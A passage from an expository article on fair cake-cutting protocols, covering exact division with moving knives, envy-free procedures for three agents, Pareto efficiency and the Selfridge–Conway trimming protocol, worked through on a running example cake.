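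The protocol adds a stage before the moving knife. The referee invents n/3 phantom agents with arbitrary values and divides the cake into 4n/3 pieces that everyone values nearly equally. Each real agent values each piece at between 1/(2n) and 1/n of the cake. The referee sets aside n of these pieces and joins the rest into a residue. Each agent then marks the residue where the part to the left, together with her favourite of the pieces still available, is worth 1/n to her. The agent with the leftmost mark takes that part and her favourite piece and leaves, and the others continue. The last agent gets the final piece and the rest of the residue.

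The last-diminisher argument shows that everyone gets at least 1/n. Every share also contains one of the nearly equal pieces, so each agent values every other share at 1/(2n) or more. Any m other shares are therefore worth at most (n + m − 1)/(2n) to her. This bound is linear in m, equals m/(m + 1) at m = 1 and m = n − 1, and is smaller in between, so the division meets the standard. Finding the nearly equal pieces takes O(n⁴) queries, and the knife stage takes only O(n²).

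When Mehra and Psomas published this protocol, it needed far fewer queries than any known way to prevent envy. Gasarch reports that envy-freeness now takes on the order of n³ queries, as the section on trimming and leftovers explains. An envy-free division meets the weaker standard, so O(n³) queries are enough for that too. The weaker standard still takes more queries than proportionality, because Mehra and Psomas prove that even the first step above proportionality in their hierarchy, which limits the combined value of all but one of the other shares, requires Ω(n²) queries.

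A stricter limit requires each agent to value any m of the other shares at no more than m/n of the cake in total. When m = n − 1, this is the same as proportionality. If the limit must also hold for m = n − 2, no protocol with a bounded number of queries can meet it. With three agents, for example, the third agent's measure could be the average of Ann's and Ben's. Ann and Ben may each value his share at no more than 1/3, but he must value it at 1/3 or more, so both must value it at exactly 1/3. The protocol would then have found a piece with the same prescribed value for two people, which is an exact division, and no bounded number of queries is enough to find one.

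## Two knives moved together: pieces both agents value equally

Cut-and-choose gives Ann and Ben at least half the cake each, but only the cutter is sure to value the two pieces equally. In 1982 A. K. Austin published a procedure in *The Mathematical Gazette* that uses two continuously moving knives to produce two pieces, each worth exactly half the cake to both agents. No protocol with a bounded number of queries can always find such an exact division.

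1. A referee slides a knife over the cake from left to right until one of the two agents calls stop.
2. The caller takes over that knife, places another at the left end of the cake, and slides both to the right. She may vary the distance between them, but neither knife may jump. By the end, the left knife must be where the right one started, and the right one must be at the right end of the cake.
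3. The other agent may call stop at any moment. If he never does, the knives stop at the end of their run. The referee cuts at both knives and tosses a coin. The winner gets the piece between the knives and the loser gets the rest.

In step 1, an agent's safe strategy is to call when the part to the left of the knife is worth half the cake to her. The agent who moves the two knives keeps the piece between them at half by her own values, and the waiting agent calls when that piece is worth half to him.

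On the example cake, Ann calls first, at 3. She values every slice at 10, so she keeps her knives exactly 3 apart.

| Knives at | Ann's value of the piece between | Ben's value of the piece between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 and 4 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 and 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 and 6 | 30 | 40 |

Ben calls stop when the knives enclose [2, 5]. Both agents value that piece at 30 and the rest, [0, 2] and [5, 6] together, also at 30.

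Two people who only want large shares could do better, for instance with the single cut at 3.5 that gives each of them 35. An exact division gains nothing from differences in taste. But neither agent minds which piece they get, so Austin's procedure is useful as a component of larger ones, including one that prevents envy among four agents.

### Why the waiting agent must see a half

The proof uses the *intermediate value theorem*. If a function f is continuous on the interval from a to b, and u is a number between f(a) and f(b), then f(c) = u for some point c in the interval. To see why, suppose f(a) is below u and f(b) is above it, and let c be the furthest point such that f stays below u everywhere before it. If f(c) were below u, f would also be below u just past c, because it cannot jump. If f(c) were above u, f would already be above u just before c. So f(c) must equal u. The theorem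 shows that c exists but not where it is, so Ben finds it by watching the knives.

Let m be the point where Ann called, and let g be Ben's value of the piece between the knives. At the start, g = v_B([0, m]), and at the end, g = v_B([m, 6]). These two pieces make up the whole cake, so either both are worth exactly half of v_B(C) to Ben, or one is worth less than half and the other more. g changes continuously because it is Ben's value of everything to the left of the right knife minus his value of everything to the left of the left knife. By the intermediate value theorem, g equals half of v_B(C) at some moment.

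Ann may also be unable to make the required movement if she gives some stretch of the cake no value. Suppose she valued the slices at 15, 15, 0, 0, 15 and 15. She would call at 2. As soon as her left knife moved off 0, her right knife would have to be beyond 4 to keep 30 between them. Ben's value would jump from 10 to slightly more than 30, so the piece would never be worth exactly half to him. Hanke and Pires (2023), in *Connectedness in weighted consensus division of graphical cakes between two agents*, found no earlier treatment of this case and gave a remedy. When the right knife reaches a stretch that Ann values at nothing, she holds the left knife still and slides the right one across. In this example, Ben calls when the right knife reaches 4, because [0, 4] is worth 30 to both of them.

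### If the other agent cheats

At every moment Ann values the piece between the knives at 30 and the rest at 30, so she gets 30 whenever Ben stops her and however the coin lands. If he stops her at once, when the knives enclose [0, 3], only he values the two pieces unequally.

Ben's guarantee holds even if Ann called dishonestly in step 1 or fails to keep the piece at half by her own values. The proof uses only the facts that the knives move continuously and end on the complement of the piece they began with. The referee can enforce both requirements by watching the knives, without knowing anyone's values. If the knives could jump, Ann could lift them from [0, 3] and put them down on [3, 6], and Ben would value the piece between them at 20, then at 40, and never at 30.

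Suppose Ann knows Ben's values and wants more than half. She can hold the left knife at 0 and slide the right one from 3 to 4. Ben then values the piece between the knives at 30 and calls. The pieces are worth 40 and 20 to Ann, but both are worth 30 to Ben. Ann gets 40 or 20 depending on the coin toss, an average of 30, which she would have got for certain by playing honestly. If the rules always gave her the piece between the knives, she would get 40 this way, and Ben would still get 30.

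Each agent can therefore make sure, alone, that both pieces are halves by their own measure. If both do so, the division is exact.

### More pieces and unequal fractions

The same movement can produce k pieces that both agents value at 1/k of the cake. Ann marks the cake into k consecutive pieces, each worth 1/k to her. If Ben also values one of them at exactly 1/k, they set it aside. Otherwise, since his k values average 1/k, some are below that and some above, so a piece below 1/k must lie next to one above it. Ann puts her knives at the ends of one of these two neighbours and slides them to the ends of the other, keeping the piece between them worth 1/k to her, until Ben calls that it is worth 1/k to him too. They set that piece aside, and both value what remains at (k − 1)/k. They push the remaining parts together and repeat with k − 1 in place of k.

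To divide the example cake into thirds, Ann marks it at 2 and 4. Ben values the pieces at 10, 20 and 30, so they set aside [2, 4], worth 20 to both. Ann then slides her knives over the remaining slices, [0, 2] and [4, 6], as if they were one interval. Ben calls when the knives enclose [4/3, 2] and [4, 16/3], together worth 20 to each of them. The outer parts, [0, 4/3] and [16/3, 6], form the last third.

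Each round adds at most two cuts, so making k pieces takes at most 2(k − 1) cuts. *Networked Fairness in Cake Cutting* (2017) allows slightly more, 2k, and uses this version as a step in dividing cake among agents in a tree-shaped network, where envy matters only between neighbours.

Agents can also use pieces they both value equally to divide the cake into unequal shares. If Ann is entitled to a third and Ben to two thirds, they make three such pieces and she takes one. This works for any fraction p/q, but not for an irrational number such as 1/√2. Hanke and Pires prove that two agents can divide the cake in any proportion if its ends are joined to form a circle. Suppose the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent, and let t be the required fraction. Ann places two knives so that the arc from the first to the second is worth t to her, and moves them all the way round the circle, keeping that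 value at t. Suppose Ben never values the arc at t. His value changes continuously, so it stays on one side of t, say above it, and always by at least some fixed amount ε. If N such arcs are laid end to end, they are worth N·t to Ann and at least N·(t + ε) to Ben. But every complete circuit is worth 1 to both, so their totals can differ only over the last, incomplete circuit, by at most 1. This is a contradiction when N·ε is greater than 1. The same argument excludes values that are always below t.

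Each agent gets one arc on a circle, but on an interval one agent's share may consist of two pieces. Hanke and Pires also apply the method to branching cakes, such as river systems and road networks, by tracing the branches one after another as a closed loop. If all the branches meet at one point, each agent gets at most two connected pieces. *Consensus Halving for Sets of Items* (2020) adapts Austin's procedure on a circle to separate items, and finds a halving for two agents that splits at most two items.

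One of the two measures can also be length. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting*, ask for shares that are all equally long and each worth at least 1/n of the cake to its owner. They prove that no protocol that always stops after finitely many queries can guarantee this, even for two agents with identical values. Two knives kept half the cake's length apart can guarantee it for two agents. If both agents value the right half at more than half the cake, the knives start around the left half and slide right until one agent values the piece between them at exactly half. That agent takes the piece, and the other, who values it at no more than half, takes the rest. If both prefer the left half, the knives start around the right half and slide left. If they prefer different halves, each takes the one they prefer. When n is a power of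 two, repeating this step divides the cake among n agents with 2n − 2 cuts, which Kawase and colleagues prove to be the fewest that always suffice.

### Exactly 1/n for each of n agents

Austin's procedure for two agents can also give each of n agents a share worth exactly 1/n to its owner. Ann and Ben first use it to divide the cake into halves. Cara and Ann then use it on Ann's half to find a piece that both value at a third of that half, and Cara takes the piece. Cara does the same with Ben's half. Ann and Ben each keep two thirds of a half, which is a third of the cake. Cara has a third of each half by her own values, and so a third of the whole. A fourth agent would take an exact quarter of each of the three shares in the same way, and further agents can be added similarly.

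On the example cake, if the coin toss leaves Ann with [2, 5] and Ben with the rest, Cara gets [10/3, 13/3] from Ann, which she and Ann both value at 10, and [0, 2] from Ben, which she and Ben both value at 10. The table gives each agent's values for all three shares, with the value of their own share in bold.

| | Ann's share: [2, 10/3] and [13/3, 5] | Ben's share: [5, 6] | Cara's share: [0, 2] and [10/3, 13/3] |
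|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | **20** | 10 | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | **20** | 20 |
| Cara | 20 | 20 | **20** |

Each agent values their own share at exactly 20, so the division is equitable as well as proportional. It is not exact, because Ann values the three shares at 20, 10 and 30, and she envies Cara. Each step makes two agents agree on the value of one piece, but Ann need not agree with Ben and Cara about the pieces those two exchange. For an agent who only wants a proportional share, the single moving knife guarantees as much with fewer cuts, and it gave Cara 40 on this cake.

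Austin's procedure for two agents also has a version with a single rotating knife, but the cake must be a flat area rather than an interval. Ann lays a long knife across the cake so that each side is worth half to her, then turns it through 180 degrees, shifting it to keep the two sides equal in her view. At the end, the knife lies along its original line with its left and right sides exchanged. If Ben valued the piece on the knife's left at less than half at the start, he values the piece now on its left at more than half. At some angle in between, he therefore values the two sides equally and calls stop, and one straight cut along the knife divides the cake into two pieces that both agents value at half.

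### The obstacle at three agents

Ann can keep a piece at half without help because she knows her own values, and Ben only has to watch. To include Cara, someone would have to move the knives so that the piece stayed at half for both Ann and Ben while Cara waited. But neither Ann nor Ben knows the other's values, and a movement that keeps the piece at half for Ann generally doesn't keep it at half for Ben. By coincidence, Cara also values [2, 5] at 30. If she valued the last two slices at 19 and 21 instead of 20 each, she would value [2, 5] at 29. The three agents would then need a third cut, because no other division made with two cuts is exact for Ann and Ben.

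Jerzy Neyman proved in 1946 that any number of agents can divide a cake into k pieces so that each agent values all the pieces equally, but he set no limit on the number of cuts (Deligkas, Filos-Ratsikas and Hollender, *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, 2020). In 1987 Noga Alon showed that n(k − 1) cuts are enough for n agents, so three agents can halve a cake with three cuts and divide it into thirds with six. For two agents this is 2(k − 1) cuts, which Austin's procedure matches. Neyman's and Alon's proofs show that a division exists but give the agents no rule for reaching it.

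Brams, Taylor and Zwicker remark in *Old and new moving-knife schemes* (1995) that moving-knife procedures generally seem easier to find than pure existence results. Exact division is an exception: Neyman's existence theorem came 36 years before Austin's procedure for two agents, and no procedure for three is known. In *A moving-knife solution to the four-person envy-free cake-division problem* (1997), the same researchers showed that a hypothetical oracle supplying exact divisions for three agents would let them extend their envy-free method from four agents to five. Amin Saberi and Ying Wang later found a moving-knife procedure for five agents that does not need this oracle, which Mackenzie and Suzuki describe in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026). Their procedure prevents envy but does not produce an exact division for three agents.

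Nobody has proved that a three-agent version of Austin's procedure is impossible. In *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Nisan (2017) suggest that one may be hard to find because all known moving-knife procedures rest on the intermediate value theorem, while the general existence proofs use stronger theorems from topology. They also describe how an impossibility proof might work. Agents can simulate any constant-step procedure in a broad class, which includes all the known ones, to within an error of ε by exchanging on the order of log²(1/ε) bits. If a three-agent exact division with a bounded number of cuts always required substantially more communication than that, no such procedure could find one. They left open whether it does.

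Deligkas and colleagues came closer to an impossibility result, but for a wider range of preferences. They drop additivity and assume only that a piece is never worth less than a smaller piece inside it. If L limits how fast an agent's value can change along the cake, two agents can find a halving accurate to within ε with O(log²(L/ε)) queries, but three agents need at least on the order of L/ε. Making ε a thousand times smaller adds relatively few queries for two agents but multiplies the minimum for three by about a thousand. The proof of this minimum does not cover additive values. If the values are additive, constant on each of a list of intervals and fully known, linear programming finds a halving efficiently for any fixed number of agents. The three-agent minimum still suggests that a moving-knife procedure for three agents would have to rely on additivity, which the two-knife procedure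 for two agents does not need.

Work published up to late 2026 appears to contain neither such a procedure nor a proof that none exists. It has made the oracle less important, though, because nearly equal pieces are often good enough. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (2026) shows how to find them with individual queries. For Ann, Ben and Cara, at most 378 marks produce three pieces that each of them values at between 19.94 and 20, leaving scraps worth at most 0.18. Halving the permitted error adds at most 27 marks. This does not answer Brânzei and Nisan's question, which limits the number of cuts, because the pieces may break into more and more fragments as the error shrinks. Aziz uses nearly equal shares in his envy-free protocol, with small buffers of cake to absorb the remaining differences.

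## Moving knives that prevent envy among three agents

Under the single moving knife, Ann envied Ben because she left before the second cut. In 1980 Walter Stromquist published a three-agent procedure that makes both cuts at once, so whoever takes the left piece can see what the other two will get. *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven* (2017) credits it as the first procedure to find a connected envy-free division. Stromquist also used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such divisions exist for any number of agents, but that proof gives no method for finding one.

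1. A referee slides a sword over the cake from left to right. Each agent holds a knife over the part to the right of the sword. Neither the sword nor the knives may jump.
2. Any agent may call stop at any moment. The referee then cuts at the sword and at the middle one of the three knives.
3. The caller gets the piece to the left of the sword. Of the other two agents, the one whose knife is nearer the sword gets the middle piece, and the other gets the right piece. If several agents call at once, the referee treats any one of them as the caller.

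To play safely, an agent keeps her knife at the point that divides the cake to the right of the sword into two pieces she values equally. She calls as soon as the piece to the left of the sword is worth as much to her as the better of the two pieces the middle knife would make of the rest.

On the example cake, Ann's knife is always nearest the sword, Ben's is in the middle and Cara's is furthest away. The referee would therefore make the second cut at Ben's knife.

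| Sword | Ann's knife | Ben's knife | Cara's knife | Ann's values: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 0, 40, 20 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 4.63 | 10, 32.5, 17.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 20, 25, 15 |
| 2⅓ | 4⅙ | 4⅔ | 4.79 | 23⅓, 23⅓, 13⅓ |

When the sword is at 2, the left piece is worth a third of the cake to Ann, so she would call under the single moving knife. Here she waits, because the middle piece is worth 25 to her and she would get it if someone else called. At 2⅓ she values the two pieces equally and calls. Ben gets the middle piece and Cara the right one.

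| | Left: [0, 2⅓] | Middle: [2⅓, 4⅔] | Right: [4⅔, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | **23⅓** | 23⅓ | 13⅓ |
| Ben | 13⅓ | **23⅓** | 23⅓ |
| Cara | 11⅔ | 21⅔ | **26⅔** |

### Why nobody envies anybody

Suppose an agent who plays safely would value the left, middle and right pieces at L, M and R if the referee cut now. Her knife splits everything to the right of the sword into two parts that she values at H each, so M + R = 2H. If the middle knife is to the right of hers, the middle piece contains all of her left half, so M is at least H and R is at most H. If the middle knife is to the left of hers, the right piece contains all of her right half, so R is at least H and M is at most H. If she holds the middle knife herself, M and R both equal H. She therefore values the piece on her knife's side of the middle knife's cut at least as much as the piece on the other side.

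If she calls, she does so when L has reached the larger of M and R. She gets the left piece, so she envies neither of the others.

If another agent calls, Rule 3 gives our agent either M or R, and she values her piece at least as much as the other. If the caller held the middle knife, the other two knives are on either side of the cut, and each remaining agent gets the piece containing her own knife. If the caller held an outer knife, the remaining agent with the middle knife values both pieces equally, and the other gets the piece containing her own knife. So our agent does not envy the other agent who stayed silent. She does not envy the caller either, because L started at zero, below the larger of M and R, and she would have called as soon as it caught up. L is therefore worth no more to her than her own piece.

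She always gets the chance to call in time, because L rises to the value of the whole cake as the sword reaches the right end, while M and R fall to zero. According to Endriss, the procedure succeeds where handing out shares one at a time fails because an agent about to call knows exactly which pieces the others will receive, so she gives up no control by claiming hers.

The proof requires the middle knife to move continuously, but it doesn't require the other two knives to be in honest positions. The rule against jumps ensures this continuity, because the middle knife moves continuously if all three knives do. Suppose Ben and Cara both hold their knives at the right end of the cake. The middle knife is then at 6, and Ann, who compares [0, x] with [x, 6], plans to call at 3. When the sword is at 2.9, Ben and Cara jump their knives to 4.45, right beside Ann's, and Ben calls at the same instant.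 He takes [0, 2.9], which Ann values at 29, and she gets a piece worth 15.5 to her, less than a third of the cake's value. If Ben and Cara have to slide their knives instead, the middle knife passes 5.8, where Ann values the left and middle pieces at 29 each, and she calls.

As in Austin's procedure, an honest agent's knife may have to jump across a stretch of cake that she values at zero. The referee can then hold the sword still while she slides her knife across that stretch.

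*Almost Envy-Free Allocations with Connected Bundles* (2018) adapts Stromquist's procedure to three agents and a row of indivisible items. The sword advances in steps instead of sliding, and between steps the algorithm updates, for each agent, the item whose placement decides which of the two sides that agent prefers. The resulting shares are connected, and any envy disappears once one item is removed from the envied share.

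### Two knives in one agent's hands

Stromquist's procedure moves four knives at once. Julius Barbanel and Steven Brams reduced this to two in *Cake Division with Minimal Cuts* (2004). Each agent first marks the point where the cake to its left is worth a third of the total to her. Suppose Ann's mark is leftmost. She then marks a second point that splits the rest into two pieces she values equally, so she values all three pieces at a third. Ben and Cara value the left piece at no more than a third, because their marks are at or to the right of Ann's. Each of them therefore values the middle or the right piece at a third or more, and each says which of these two is better.

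If they name different pieces, each takes the one they named and Ann takes the left piece. Nobody envies anybody, and no knife has had to move.

If Ben and Cara both name the middle piece, Ann puts a knife at each end of it and moves the knives towards each other, keeping the two outer pieces equal in her eyes. Since the middle piece shrinks to nothing, Ben or Cara must find it equal to the better of the outer pieces at some moment before the knives meet. The first to do so calls stop and takes that outer piece, the other takes the middle piece, and Ann takes the remaining outer piece.

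If both name the right piece, Ann moves both knives to the right, keeping the left and middle pieces equal in her eyes, so the right piece shrinks toward nothing. Ben or Cara calls out as soon as one of them finds the right piece equal to the better of the other two. The caller takes the better of those two, the other of Ben and Cara takes the right piece, and Ann takes what is left.

The reasoning is the same for both movements. The caller gets a piece that ties for best. The silent agent gets the contested piece, which that agent still values at least as much as either of the others. Ann gets one of the two pieces she has kept equal, and the contested piece, which was worth a third to her at the start, has only lost value since.

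On the example cake the first marks are at 2, 3 and 4, so Ann's is leftmost, and she puts her second mark at 4. Ben values the three pieces at 10, 20 and 30, and Cara values them at 10, 10 and 40. Both name the right piece. Ann values length alone, so when her left knife is at x she keeps the right one at 2x. Ben calls when [x, 2x] and [2x, 6] are worth the same to him:

10x = 10(5 − 2x) + 20, which gives x = 2⅓.

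The cuts are again at 2⅓ and 4⅔, and Ben takes the middle piece, Cara the right and Ann the left, as before. The two procedures give the same result on this cake because in both the knives stop where Ann is indifferent between the left and middle pieces and Ben is indifferent between the middle and right ones.

An agent who waits for more can end up envious. If Ben didn't call, Cara would find the middle and right pieces equal a little later, with the knives at 2.4 and 4.8. She would take the middle piece, and Ben would have to accept the right one, which he values at 22, while he values the middle one at 24.

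Even if Ann cheats with the knives, Ben and Cara's own comparisons of the pieces keep them safe, as long as the knives do not jump and the contested piece shrinks to nothing by the end. Ben and Cara can call whenever they like without harming Ann, because she will always get one of two pieces she considers tied for best.

The result can depend on which end of the cake the procedure starts from. Brânzei and Nisan describe the mirror image, in which each agent marks off a third at the right end and the agent with the rightmost mark also makes the second mark. On the example cake, Ben and Cara tie at 5. If Ben wins the tie, he makes his second mark at 3, and he values [0, 3], [3, 5] and [5, 6] at 20 each. Ann prefers the left piece, which she values at 30, and Cara prefers the middle one, which she values at 25, so they take those and Ben keeps the right piece. Compared with the other direction,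 Ann gains 6⅔, Ben loses 3⅓ and Cara loses 1⅔, but there is no envy either way.

### Using a second dimension, or more cuts

One knife is enough if the cake is flat. Robertson and Webb's 1998 book on cake cutting gives a procedure for this, and *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven* sets it out for a convex cake. The agents again mark thirds from the left, with parallel lines, and the agent with the leftmost line, say Ann, takes the piece to its left. She and Ben then cut the rest in two with the rotating version of Austin's procedure. Ann turns the knife, keeping the two sides equal in her eyes, and Ben calls when they are also equal in his. Cara picks a side and Ben gets the other.

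Ann values all three pieces at a third, so she envies no one. Ben thinks the two sides are equal and Cara has chosen between them, so neither envies the other. Both think Ann's piece is worth at most a third, and each has at least half of the rest, so neither envies Ann. If Ben calls at the wrong angle, only he can lose out, because Ann is indifferent between the sides and Cara still chooses between them.

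The cake in the example can be treated as a strip six units long and one unit wide, with each slice's value spread evenly across its width. Ann takes [0, 2]. Every line through the centre of the remaining rectangle halves it for her. Ben values the left half of the rectangle at 20 and the right half at 30, and he finds the sides equal only when the knife lies lengthwise. The cut runs along the middle of the strip, and Ben and Cara each get a long, narrow piece worth 25 to them.

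A knife cannot be rotated over an interval, but Austin's two-knife procedure can replace the rotating knife if one more cut is allowed. *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* describes this version. Once Ann has called at a third, she and Ben use Austin's procedure to divide the rest into two parts that both of them consider equal in value. Cara then picks any of the three pieces, Ben picks next and Ann takes the last. In the example, Ann's third is [0, 2], and Ben stops her knives when they enclose [3.5, 5.5], worth 20 to her and 25 to him. Cara chooses that piece, worth 32.5 to her. Ben takes the disconnected remainder, [2, 3.5] and [5.5, 6], worth 25 to him.

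The same notes contain a procedure for a round cake. Ann holds three knives that run from the centre to the edge and rotates them, keeping the three wedges equal by her values. When each knife reaches the next one's starting point, the wedges are the same as at the start, but each lies between a different pair of knives. Ben's favourite must therefore have switched from one pair of knives to another during the rotation, and when it switched, he had two wedges tied for best. Whichever of Ben and Cara first sees such a tie calls. The other then picks first, the caller second and Ann last. The notes also address why anyone would call, since calling gives away the first pick. Calling at a tie is enough to rule out envy, whereas an agent who holds out for the first pick depends on the other to call, and if both hold out, the procedure never ends.

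Saul Levmore and Elizabeth Early Cook published another procedure for a flat cake in a book of puzzles and games in 1981. Ann cuts three pieces that she values equally. If Ben and Cara have different favourites, they take them. Otherwise, the referee slides a knife across their common favourite from left to right, while Ann holds a second knife at right angles to it and keeps the part already passed split into halves she values equally. Each half goes with one of the other two pieces, making two bundles. The bundles grow as the part ahead of the referee's knife shrinks. The first of Ben and Cara to think a bundle is as good as the shrinking part calls out and takes that bundle. The other gets the shrinking part, and Ann gets the remaining bundle. She values the two bundles equally, and each is worth at least a third of the cake to her.

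On the strip, Ann cuts at 2 and 4, and Ben and Cara both prefer [4, 6]. Ben calls when the referee's knife reaches 4⅔. He gets [2, 4] plus half the width of [4, 4⅔], and Ann gets [0, 2] plus the other half. Ann, Ben and Cara value their own shares at 23⅓, 23⅓ and 26⅔. Stromquist's procedure gives them the same values with two cuts instead of four.

| Procedure | Cake | Moving knives | Cuts | Connected shares | Outsider moves a knife | Own values of Ann, Ben, Cara |
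|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stromquist | interval | 4 | 2 | yes | yes | 23⅓, 23⅓, 26⅔ |
| Barbanel–Brams, from the left | interval | 2 | 2 | yes | no | 23⅓, 23⅓, 26⅔ |
| A third, then Austin | interval | 2 | 3 | not always | no, if the agents mark thirds | 20, 25, 32½ |
| Robertson–Webb rotating knife | flat | 1 | 2 | yes, if convex | no | 20, 25, 25 |
| Three rotating knives | round | 3 | 3 | yes | no | 20, 25, 25 |
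| Levmore–Cook | flat | 2 | 4 | not always | yes | 23⅓, 23⅓, 26⅔ |

The values for the round cake come from joining the ends of the example interval, where Cara calls with the knives at 1, 3 and 5. Even when no outsider moves a knife, somebody has to check that the knives do not jump. For three agents on an interval, Barbanel–Brams seems the best choice on most counts, because it makes the fewest cuts possible and only one agent has to keep pieces equal while the knives move. Its continuous motion is hard to avoid, since no finite series of queries can always find a connected envy-free division for three agents (see the section on replacing continuous motion). All the procedures here rely on the assumption that no part of the cake is unwanted.

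Levmore and Cook proposed an extension of their procedure to four agents, but it later turned out to fail in some cases. Barbanel and Brams extended theirs to four agents with three cuts, but it could leave one agent envious. They also found a procedure that prevents envy among all four. It needs at most five cuts, compared with eleven for an earlier procedure, but the shares might be disconnected. They asked whether three cuts could be enough, and *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (2023) lists this as a question that had stayed open even for moving knives.

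### Free of envy, yet wasteful

Two agents can sometimes improve on an envy-free division by trading. After Stromquist's procedure, Ben holds [2⅓, 4⅔] and Cara holds [4⅔, 6]. If Ben gives Cara [4, 4⅔] in exchange for [5½, 6], he gives up cake he values at 6⅔ for cake he values at 10, and she gives up cake she values at 10 for cake she values at 13⅓. Ann's share stays the same.

| | Ann's share: [0, 2⅓] | Ben's share: [2⅓, 4] and [5½, 6] | Cara's share: [4, 5½] |
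|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | **23⅓** | 21⅔ | 15 |
| Ben | 13⅓ | **26⅔** | 20 |
| Cara | 11⅔ | 18⅓ | **30** |

Ben and Cara are both better off, Ann is no worse off, and there is still no envy, so the procedure's original division was not Pareto-optimal. The improvement requires a third cut, which leaves Ben with two separate pieces.

Gale (1993) proved that no connected division can make every agent better off than a connected envy-free division does. For three agents, let the envy-free division have cuts at p and q, with p to the left of q, and let a rival division have cuts at p′ and q′ in the same order. If p′ is no further right than p, the rival's left piece fits inside the old left piece. If p′ is beyond p but q′ is no further right than q, the rival's middle piece fits inside the old middle piece. If p′ is beyond p and q′ is beyond q, the rival's right piece fits inside the old right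 piece. In every case, some new piece J lies inside some old piece I. Whoever gets J values it at no more than I, and she valued I at no more than her old share because she envied nobody, so she is no better off under the rival division.

If every agent also gives some value to every stretch of the cake, the envy-free division is Pareto-optimal among connected divisions. When the cuts differ at all, some J is strictly smaller than its I, so whoever gets J is worse off than before. The earlier cake with eight slices, one of which was worthless to Dan, illustrates why the condition matters.

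Gale's argument also depends on the cake having two ends, because the wedges of a round pie can all turn a little without any new wedge fitting inside an old one. He asked whether a pie always has a division into wedges that is both envy-free and efficient, and Barbanel, Brams and Stromquist later found pies that have none.

If disconnected shares are allowed, even cut-and-choose can be wasteful. In Gale's example, two people share a loaf that both value symmetrically about its middle, but one prefers the crust and the other the inside. Cutting the loaf in half gives each of them half the value, but both do better if the crust lover takes the two ends and the other takes the middle. Endriss observes that no procedure with a bounded number of cuts can guarantee efficiency among all divisions, even for two agents. Their tastes may alternate along the cake in any number of stripes, and giving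 each stripe to the person who values it more takes a cut at almost every boundary.

The obstacle in the three-agent example is different, since the better division needs only three cuts. Ben knows that he would like [5½, 6] more than [4, 4⅔], but he can't tell from watching Cara's knife whether she would accept the exchange. Suppose the last slice were still worth 20 to Cara, but with 5 in its first half and 15 in its second. Her knife stays between 4.5 and 4.8 throughout the run, and its position depends only on the values to its left and the total to its right. Those have not changed, so the knife would follow the same path and Ann would still call at 2⅓. Yet in the exchange Cara would now give up 15 and receive 13⅓, leaving her with 25 instead of 26⅔. A rule that ordered the exchange after this run would harm Cara if she had these new values, and a rule that forbade it would block an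 improvement if she had the original ones. Distinguishing the two cases requires asking Cara a question that is not part of Stromquist's procedure. She and Ben are free to bargain once they have their shares, and either can refuse a bad offer.

A referee who knows everyone's values can choose a better division, even among connected ones. Brams and Landweber (2018), in *3 Persons, 2 Cuts*, have the agents submit complete value functions instead of using moving knives. The referee can then find an envy-free division that makes the smallest of the three shares, each measured by its owner, as large as possible. On the example cake, this is the earlier division with cuts at 2.4 and 4.8, in which each agent values their own share at 24. Stromquist's procedure gives Ann and Ben only 23⅓ each. If the others lie, an honest agent still won't envy anyone, but the smallest share may not be as large as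 possible.

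## Trimming and leftovers: envy-free protocols for four or more agents

Three agents can also avoid envy without a moving knife. Around 1960, the mathematician John Selfridge found a protocol that uses only ordinary cuts and choices, and John Conway later discovered it independently.

1. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. Ben trims his favourite piece until it is worth the same to him as his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside. If two pieces already tie for best, he trims nothing.
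3. Cara picks a piece, then Ben, then Ann. If Cara leaves the trimmed piece, Ben must take it.
4. Either Ben or Cara now holds the trimmed piece. The other of the two cuts the trimmings into three parts that he or she values equally. The holder of the trimmed piece picks a part first, Ann picks second, and whoever cut the trimmings takes the last part.

On the example cake, Ann cuts at 2 and 4. Ben values the pieces at 10, 20 and 30, so he trims [4, 5] from the right piece and leaves [5, 6], which ties with the middle piece at 20. Cara now values the pieces at 10, 10 and 20 and takes [5, 6]. Ben takes [2, 4], and Ann takes [0, 2]. Because Cara holds the trimmed piece, Ben cuts [4, 5] into thirds. All three agents value that slice uniformly, so they are indifferent between the thirds. Suppose Cara picks the right third, Ann the middle and Ben the left.

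| | Ann's share: [0, 2] and [4⅓, 4⅔] | Ben's share: [2, 4⅓] | Cara's share: [4⅔, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | **23⅓** | 23⅓ | 13⅓ |
| Ben | 13⅓ | **23⅓** | 23⅓ |
| Cara | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | **26⅔** |

The agents value their own shares exactly as they did under Stromquist's procedure. The protocol may need five cuts instead of the two in Stromquist's procedure, but it doesn't require the agents to watch a moving knife.

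Nobody envies anybody after step 3. Cara picked first. Ben had two pieces tied for best, and Cara can have taken only one of them. Ann gets an untrimmed piece, because Ben or Cara must take the trimmed one. In her eyes, that piece is a third of the cake and nobody else has more.

In step 4, Cara again picks first, and Ben has divided the trimmings into three parts he values equally. Ann picks before Ben, so she does not envy him. She may prefer Cara's part of the trimmings to her own, but she cannot envy Cara's whole share, because the trimmed piece and all the trimmings together made up one of the three pieces that Ann cut to be equal at the start. Even if Cara received all the trimmings, Ann would value Cara's share at no more than a third of the cake.

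### An advantage that the leftovers cannot undo

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor called Ann's position towards Cara an *irrevocable advantage*. Most later papers say that Ann *dominates* Cara. Let Xᵢ be the share that agent i holds so far, and let R be the *residue*, the cake that the protocol has not yet allocated. Agent i dominates agent j if

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ) + vᵢ(R).

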